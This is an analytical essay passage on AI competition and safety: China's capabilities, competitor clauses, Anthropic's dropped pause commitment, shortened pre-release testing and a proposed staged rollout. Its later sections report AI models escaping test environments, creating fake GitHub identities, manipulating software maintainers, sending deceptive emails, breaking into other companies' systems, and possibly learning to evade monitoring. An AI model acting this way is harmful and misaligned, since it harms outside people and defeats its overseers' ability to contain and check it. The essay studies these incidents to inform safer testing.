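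However, we can't infer from the present gap what would happen if the United States slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a part that comes from China's own chips, data and talent, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models for research. If American progress slowed, the second part would probably grow more slowly too.

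An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that China is six months behind and that both countries now advance at the same speed. The United States then slows to half speed. If China can keep up its full speed, it gains half a month every month and catches up in

6 / 0.5 = 12 months.

If it can manage only 60 per cent of that speed on its own, it gains a tenth of a month every month and needs

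6 / 0.1 = 60 months.

The truth would probably lie between these figures, because China could keep copying existing American models until it had nearly caught up with them. China's progress seems to depend partly on what American companies build and release, whereas Premise 3 treats a rival's progress as independent of ours.

### What is China trying to build?

China clearly wants strong AI. Anthropic notes that the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that it started major domestic chip programmes years before the American export controls. The armed forces already buy commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The government's AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and the state.

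None of this shows that China would race to build superintelligence if the United States slowed down. A government can want AI in its factories, ministries and weapons without wanting a system far more intelligent than any human, just as it can want nuclear power stations without wanting a bomb. AI+ is mainly about using AI widely, and the chip programmes would make sense whether or not China's leaders believed in superintelligence.

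Some Chinese companies are aiming at the step that worries Amodei most, AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The author's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. This could make them less eager to race for superintelligence but also less afraid of it, and a developer that sees little danger in automating AI research has little reason to stop when a rival does.

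The Chinese Communist Party has begun to discuss the danger openly. According to jacquesthibs, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned on 16 November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims conflict with what people want from it, and that humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no Chinese publication as authoritative had used stronger words about the risk of extinction. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese term translated as "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "intelligence burst".

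Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks in the warning, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reported that China had also called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States. Chinese leaders have since discussed guardrails with the Americans. Still, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries in September as worrying about AI while racing to develop it.

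The Fudan analysis expresses doubt that anyone could verify a pause, because a company can train models secretly in private data centres and keep algorithmic advances to itself. It also notes that the US Defense Department has agreements with eight technology firms to use their AI on classified networks, which makes American development harder to observe. Chinese readers therefore have their own reasons to suspect that a rival would go ahead.

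### The national race argument at its strongest

In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." Anthropic's May paper gives the fullest version of his case.

Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch, arrest and punish others, and that this has limited their reach. Powerful AI might do much of this work instead. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the state already combines facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and to China's exports of such technology to other autocrats.

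A lead in AI could also bring military power. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws on its own. The makers of Firefox used the model defensively and fixed more security bugs in one month with its help than in all of 2025, which gives some idea of how useful first access would be. A leading country could also use AI to speed up its research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a small lead might grow.

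Chinese developers have published less evidence of safety testing. In 2025 only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluation results, and none published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the American government tested models with a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

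Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world is at stake. If he is right, even a small chance that China would go ahead alone is a strong reason not to stop.

Staying ahead doesn't necessarily require going as fast as possible. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation, which would hold China back without speeding anyone up. It warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures. It also dislikes the word "race" because there may be no finish line after which one side has won for good.

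### Is a lead worth racing for?

Critics question nearly every step from "China is building strong AI" to "we must get there first". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries. Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. The logical point is fair, although Anthropic does cite some harm abroad, such as hacking and the export of surveillance technology. Neither comes close to showing that China would use a lead in AI to dominate the world.

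In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

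Racing might also be bad for a country that cares only about its own interests. It would leave less time for safety research, and a disaster at home would hurt the leading country as much as a foreign attack. A nuclear power that expected to fall permanently behind might threaten war before that happened. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that winner-takes-all thinking in Washington raises the risk of conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan. Winning might not bring domination, because a losing country with nuclear weapons could still deter the winner.

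Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries compete, and asks whether giving up safety rules would help them win. He thinks this "Regulation Sacrifice" makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and the faster country ends up safer, and he rejects all three assumptions. His best evidence is about how long leads last. A benchmark gap shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and a lead that shrinks that fast is a poor reason to weaken safety rules permanently.

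His evidence that good rules help innovation is less convincing. It includes a pilot programme in which 67 per cent of participants said that a voluntary risk framework had streamlined their work, and a 15 per cent rise in funding for financial technology firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision. Neither is strong evidence about a limit on the speed of frontier AI, because such a limit is meant to slow developers down. Short leads make racing less worthwhile, but they also support the prediction in premise 3 that somebody else will soon have a comparable system.

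Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American talk of a race to superintelligence goes beyond the evidence about China's aims. He and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that race rhetoric can be dangerous even when no race is under way, because it makes cooperation look naive and may start the race it describes. Abiri adds that the rhetoric suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Their interest in the story doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence than they usually offer.

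### The German bomb and the missile gap

Americans have twice raced against a rival that was much further behind than they feared. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because they thought Germany might build one first. One of them, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat, recalls in *Leaving the Bomb Project*, a 1985 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that he believed only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one.

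The German army decided in 1942 that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. In November 1944 an American scientific mission found documents in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made, as its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, describes in *Alsos* (1947). Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had given up, and left the project at Christmas. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. He writes that some wanted to see whether their calculations were right, while others hoped to shorten the war with Japan or feared for their careers. The United States used the bomb in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

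The "missile gap" was also an error about a rival's strength. In February 1960 a US National Intelligence Estimate forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready to launch by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in that year's presidential election. By September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States was ahead, but it went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its own force and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970.

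In both cases people overestimated a secretive rival, and the work continued after they learned they were wrong. The missile gap also suggests that mistakenly believing in a race can help start one. A developer that relies on premise 3 should therefore keep checking it and say in advance what it would do if the premise proved false.

But two cases prove little, especially when people remember them because the fears were wrong. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. Biological weapons are a worse example for critics of the race argument. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them but then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest ever. Rotblat's original fear was reasonable too, since Germany had excellent physicists and the Allies could not be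 sure what they were doing. The evidence about China is better in one respect, because anyone can test the models Chinese companies release.

For states, premise 3 is well supported if it means only that China will keep building strong AI. The stronger claim, that China would race to superintelligence even if the United States held back, is a guess. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers the danger serious enough to rule out a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, proposes testing the claim instead. He wants the United States to pause AI research, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. The United States would lose part of its lead during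 this test. In the invented example, that loss would be easy to accept if China needed five years to catch up, but much harder if it needed one.

### Developers who publish their weights

Premise 3 is already true of existing open-weight models, since the copies remain available even if a company holds back. According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers have promoted open weights partly because security teams can inspect and adapt the models for defence. Some American companies publish weights as well. With so many possible publishers, one company's decision to hold back has little effect on what the public can download.

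The future of open models is less certain. Anthropic observes that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, and that investors have begun to worry about how open models will make money. If this continues, the strongest open models may fall further behind the closed ones. Closed developers also affect how soon open models advance, because others can distil the models they release.

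"Open models will do it anyway" is therefore a good excuse for releasing a system that can do no more than existing open models, but a poor one if the system is six months ahead of them, because software companies and governments could use that time to prepare.

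## What has competition done to safety testing?

If rivals are about to release comparable systems, a developer may lose customers with every week it spends testing. OpenAI has reportedly shortened its tests, and several developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival's are weaker. But developers have also copied good practices from each other, so competition can strengthen safety practices as well as weaken them.

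### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but by 2025 they sometimes had less than a week with a new model. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said a current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

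OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, according to The Decoder. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model still in development. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models.

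The point about automation is partly right, since a developer doesn't need months to produce 100,000 test conversations. More testing time alone would probably not have stopped the flattering GPT-4o update later that month, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

Automation helps less with tests that need people. To find out how much a model helps with biological weapons, for example, researchers may have to watch people do laboratory work. Anthropic (2026) supported a large trial of this kind and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. So even if nobody cuts a test short, competition can weaken testing by leading developers to release new models every few months, before longer studies of the old ones are finished.

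Some outside testers publish how long they had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects many of these figures, including one from SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. With Apollo Research's three days on GPT-6 Astra added, recent OpenAI models look like this:

| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
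| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The table is weak evidence of a steady decline because the testers were doing different jobs. Only METR appears twice, and a difference of one week between two models proves little. Others were also testing at the same time, including Microsoft, which had more than 70 experts attack GPT-5 over several weeks. The table does support the weaker claim that outside testers now get days or weeks, while GPT-4's testers reportedly had months.

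What testers can examine may matter as much as how long they have. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off, so it measured the model's knowledge, not how well the filters worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of the model's safeguards, and objects that this left the public relying on OpenAI's word.

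OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and at the US government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. It also told METR about incidents inside the company. But METR (2026) warned that if later models misbehaved less, they might have learned to evade monitoring, and that a traditional test before release could not rule this out. Checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Three months later, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access of roughly this kind (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Outside testing has therefore become deeper in some ways, though the deadlines are short.

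### Competitor clauses

In a *safety framework*, a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to them. Some frameworks contain a *competitor clause*, which makes the developer's precautions depend on what its rivals do.

Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they measured a model's risk against what rivals' models already made possible. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research nonprofit, examined this practice in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025).

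The six differ a lot. Amazon compared its models only with "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include rival models. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September but still allowed for weaker security if other public models were as capable and less secure.

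Meta counted a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would reach the threshold, because the catastrophe could happen with the other one. By the same definition, neither bullet would be critical in Parfit's example of two gunmen who shoot a person at the same time, when either shot alone would have killed. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

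In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rival developers to its *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in some dangerous area without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

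These limits have some value because OpenAI must keep its safety standards above its rival's, so two developers with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. But the clause still lets developers lower their standards towards those of the least careful developer, which may have no such rule.

### What a developer would have to know

Williams and colleagues argue that before a developer lowers its safeguards, it must establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same.

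Developers find it hard to judge the capability of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To judge a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on press releases, which can be exaggerated, and on test results that aren't comparable with its own.

Safeguards are even harder to compare. Companies keep some of them secret, and a model's replies don't reveal everything the company does to prevent misuse. Either kind of mistake can lead a developer to weaken its safeguards when it shouldn't, and commercial pressure gives it a reason to make such mistakes.

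Whether the total risk would stay the same depends on the kind of harm. Competitor clauses make most sense for deliberate misuse. Refusing to help a terrorist may achieve little if a rival's model already offers the same help and the terrorist knows about that model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. A well-known company that lowered its safeguards might help people who had never heard of the more dangerous model.

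Accidents, such as bad medical advice or replies that worsen a mental health crisis, grow with the number of people exposed. Suppose a careless rival has 100 million users and seriously harms 10 in every million each week, while we have 400 million users and harm 1 in every million. The weekly total is

1,000 + 400 = 1,400 people.

If we relax our safeguards until we harm 9 in every million, we are still slightly safer than the rival, but the total is now

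1,000 + 3,600 = 4,600 people.

OpenAI's clause would not allow this, because it covers only a few areas of severe danger and forbids a meaningful increase in risk. The example shows why being safer than the worst competitor is a poor standard by itself.

The risk of losing control adds up in a similar way. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same independent risk raises the chance of at least one escape to 1 − 0.99², or almost 2 per cent. The danger could be greater if escaped models exchanged code or strategies.

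Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose developers regard a 5 per cent increase in total risk as too small to matter. After 15 such increases, the risk is 1.05^15, or about 2.1 times what it was. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point would make the drift visible. Anthropic does this when it assesses whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, by comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

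Regulators in other industries and courts are less willing to accept this kind of comparison. The GovAI researchers find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully argue that he would have become ill without the exposure at that mine, but some courts would hold all of the operators liable. A developer that installed a safeguard and then removed it because of a rival would be in an especially weak position, since it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

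### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required, and committed the company to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

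Anthropic's commitment always had an exception, which later grew. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have consulted governments first. From October 2024, a footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

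On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the commitment to pause. (Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview the same day, though the company's explanation of the new policy does not mention the model.) The main reason Anthropic gave was that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

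This is the bold form of premise 4, that holding back makes things worse, stated as a forecast. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. It said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but this did not show that they were dangerous. It also said that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no single company could provide some of the safeguards it might need later. For example, the highest security standard in a RAND report, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible", according to RAND.

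As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could lead to a costly pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals, and the company publicly grades its progress on them. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger of its models and explain why the company is proceeding despite that danger.

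If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. This is better than an excuse after the fact, because the company has to make the race argument in writing while people can still object. But Anthropic chooses the goals and usually judges whether it has met them.

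Williams and Freund identify a less obvious change in Anthropic's default. Under its old policy, the company planned for strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up. It now plans for weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. As a result, strong safeguards no longer stay in place by default when nobody knows what rivals are doing.

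### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's remaining promises about competitors are in Appendix A of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still listed as the latest version in December (Anthropic, 2026). Two of the promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

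| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument for their safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
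| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A developer that cites its rivals as a reason to proceed should be able to say what would make it stop, and Anthropic does so here. Its promise to match careful competitors also fits the coordination game.

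But neither promise to delay applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the situation the race argument describes. Both promises also depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a situation applies.

The appendix does not stop Anthropic from being cautious in other cases. Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it might still pause when none of the promises applied, and it writes in version 3.4 that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. These statements give outsiders nothing to hold the company to, since any company may pause its own work. Still, Anthropic used this freedom on 30 November to pause the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models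 to improve safety*, and it also delayed training its next model.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many people had understood the old policy as a promise that Anthropic would stop if it could not make its models safe, and some felt deceived when the company dropped it. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed version 3 among nine complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

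Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about the minefield in 2022, led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also grants that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Critics answer that a promise was never a commitment if the company can rewrite it whenever keeping it becomes too difficult.

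Karnofsky is right about the text, so Anthropic did not violate the policy as written. But the company had left the exception in a footnote and, as Williams and Freund note, failed to correct people who thought the pause was binding. It then removed the commitment without waiting for the exception to apply, because of what it expected competitors to do, so the people who trusted it have a reasonable complaint. Readers of Appendix A now have to consider that Anthropic may revise that too.

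Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the commitment and actually paused, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred openly dropping the commitment to keeping a promise the company wouldn't honour. Their strongest objection was that if no developer can act alone, as Anthropic argues, the company should be pushing harder for regulation. They also worried that other companies would use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like Risk Reports in return.

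### The race to the top

In a *race to the bottom*, each competitor cuts precautions because the others do. Anthropic hopes for the opposite, a *race to the top*, in which one firm's good practice pushes others to match it. Amodei stresses that a race to the top does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

He writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media. This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. But he doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

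Safety frameworks are the best public example of AI developers copying each other. OpenAI published one within months of Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. California, New York and the European Union later wrote similar requirements into law. Some companies also adopted filters like Anthropic's, which are meant to block help with biological weapons. Recruiting and promises to governments both contributed to the spread of frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks, and several did so just before the next summit in February 2025.

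Competitor clauses may have spread in the same way. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, and within six months Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had published frameworks that compared their models' risks with what was already available. The timing doesn't prove that they copied Anthropic, but if rivals imitate its good practices, they can also imitate its exceptions.

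Customers can also reward the less careful company. Amodei said in October that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He also said that by keeping its Mythos-class models from the public between February and June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". These disadvantages make Anthropic's restraint more credible, but they also give its rivals a reason not to follow.

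Amodei thinks a company has more influence when it leads, though still some when it doesn't, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that believes this can also be tempted to justify almost any investment in staying ahead as an investment in safety. One of Calvin's complaints was about Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that better.

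### How to tell which effect is stronger

Most clear examples of developers copying each other involve steps that don't delay a release much, such as publishing a policy or adding a filter. Even Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards doesn't require it to wait. The evidence for a race to the top is much weaker for long tests and pauses, which give rivals time to catch up. OpenAI may have limited its cyber models more because of US officials than because of Anthropic's example.

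Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Developers could publish the date each outside tester received a model, how much the model changed afterwards, and which tests they dropped to meet the launch date. If competition shortens tests, the same tester should get less time when a rival has just launched a strong model than when no rival has.

If Amodei's theory is right, rivals should adopt some of Anthropic's expensive practices without a government order, and keep them even when sales suffer. It would count against the theory if they copied only the cheap ones. The removal of the commitment to pause allows another test, which is to compare what the other companies promised before February 2026 with what they promise a year later.

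## What would responsible staged testing look like?

A developer can't find every danger before release, and competition may not give it a year to look. It can still limit how many people an undiscovered fault reaches by starting with a small group and expanding to a larger group only after the model has done well with the previous one. The five-stage procedure below mostly combines practices that developers already use, revised to address what went wrong in 2025 and 2026. The group sizes are rough suggestions.

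| Stage | It may begin when | People with access | What the developer monitors | Who may stop it | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted internal use | A separate team has tried and failed to break the containment, and quick tests have found no unmanaged danger | Tens of staff, then hundreds | Every session, including agents' actions and network traffic | Anyone on call, or an automatic alarm | Cancel the model's credentials and halt its agents |
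| Selected outside testers | Staff can explain every serious incident so far, and the testers' own set-up has passed the containment check | Dozens | The same, plus the testers' findings | The developer or the testers | Close the testers' accounts |
| Vetted users | The model has a use that justifies the remaining risk, and the users can handle its mistakes | Thousands, in known organisations | Misuse, stolen accounts, damage to partners' systems | The developer, a partner, or an outside reviewer | Cancel one organisation's access |
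| Limited public access | The public safeguards have held up against skilled attackers | 10,000, then growing in steps | Samples of conversations, complaints, and a comparison with users of the old model | The developer, the reviewer, or a government | Return users to the old model |
| General release | The results have held up among at least a million users | Anyone | The same, plus long-term studies by outsiders | The same | Return everyone to the old model |

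The number of people with access to a system is only the minimum number exposed to it. An agent with a live internet connection can affect anyone, so the first two stages should run without one wherever possible.

The stopping rule deliberately makes it easier to stop a stage than to restart it. Any of the people listed can stop a stage, but only someone outside the project can approve a restart. A needless stop usually delays testing by hours or days. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert, and two weeks later its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

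The developer should also build the tools to withdraw a system before it needs them. In June, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't tell which users the government's order covered.

### Why the first gate comes before internal use

Testing a finished model shortly before launch is too late for some of the worst dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model used inside a company might also run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers known misalignment, or misalignment that appears only in certain situations, more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's own use of its models than through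 customers' use.

Anthropic already reviews its models before internal use, but its 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed the most serious problems, and a longer check of the same kind might have missed them too. Since such a review can't establish that a model is safe, its role is to limit the damage the model can do while staff find out. At first, only a few people would use the model, for routine tasks, and it would have no access to the live internet or the company's AI research. The company would then lift these restrictions one at a time.

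The gate also has to cover tests in which the model can take actions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have reached real systems from such tests, so someone has to check that the test environment is isolated before running a model with reduced safeguards in it.

### Outside testers need containment too

Tests can still be dangerous when an outside body runs them. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking skills this summer, it asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice, and the model ran without the public version's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

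In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, manipulated the people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails. In a similar incident, one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems after an outside testing firm misconfigured a test.

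Staging would have helped here as well. If the chance of such an action was 9/43, or 21 per cent, in each run, the chance of seeing none in the first ten runs was

(34/43)^10 ≈ 10 per cent.

If someone had watched the first ten runs, they would very probably have found the problem before the other 33 began. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

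### How large should each step be?

Suppose a stage has produced n uses without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. If the next stage is k times as large, it will have k × n uses, and at that bound the expected number of failures is

(3/n) × k × n = 3k.

A doubling could therefore produce up to about 6 serious failures, and a tenfold expansion could produce up to about 30. These bounds don't depend on n, so a developer that expands tenfold after a billion clean uses faces the same bound as one that does so after a thousand. A long clean record justifies continuing at the present size much better than it justifies a big jump.

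In practice a developer would not let all 30 failures happen if it noticed the first few. The harm before a stop is

failure rate × daily uses × days to detection.

With a failure rate of one in a million, 100 million uses a day and seven days to detection, that is

0.000001 × 100,000,000 × 7 = 700 failures.

Detecting the problem in one day instead of seven would cut the failures from 700 to 100, as would admitting a seventh as many users. Better monitoring can therefore reduce failures as much as a smaller stage, without delaying anything. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within three days, but needed almost eight weeks to stop the tests in which its agents were escaping. If the response here took eight weeks, there would be about 5,600 failures instead of 700.

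We can combine the two formulas. After n clean uses, the number of failures before a stop is at most about 3/n × daily uses × days to detection. With 10 million clean uses, 5 million daily uses in the next stage and three days to detection, the bound is about 4.5 failures.

These figures hold only if the developer notices every failure. If its monitoring catches only one in five, a clean record is five times weaker as evidence, and a doubling could produce up to 30 failures instead of 6. The figures also depend on the next group using the model as the last one did. Security engineers at a bank ask different questions from teenagers, so the count should restart from zero when the public first gets access. A developer could offer the new model to a random selection of users, tell them it is on trial, and let them keep the old one. Some will decline, but those who accept will probably resemble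 the public more than a group of volunteers would.

Going from 10,000 users to 500 million takes 16 doublings or five tenfold steps. If each step lasts a week, the rollout takes 16 weeks by doubling or five weeks by tenfold steps. The faster schedule seems reasonable for faults like clumsy advice, and the slower one for faults that could seriously hurt someone.

Neither is acceptable if a single failure would be a catastrophe. To bring the bound down to a 1 per cent chance of one failure in the next stage, the developer would need 3k = 0.01, so k would be 1/300 and the next stage would have to be 300 times smaller than the last. A clean record alone can never justify growth at that level of risk. The developer needs other evidence, such as good reason to believe that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that its safeguards will withstand determined attackers.

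### GPT-2 and the problem of open weights

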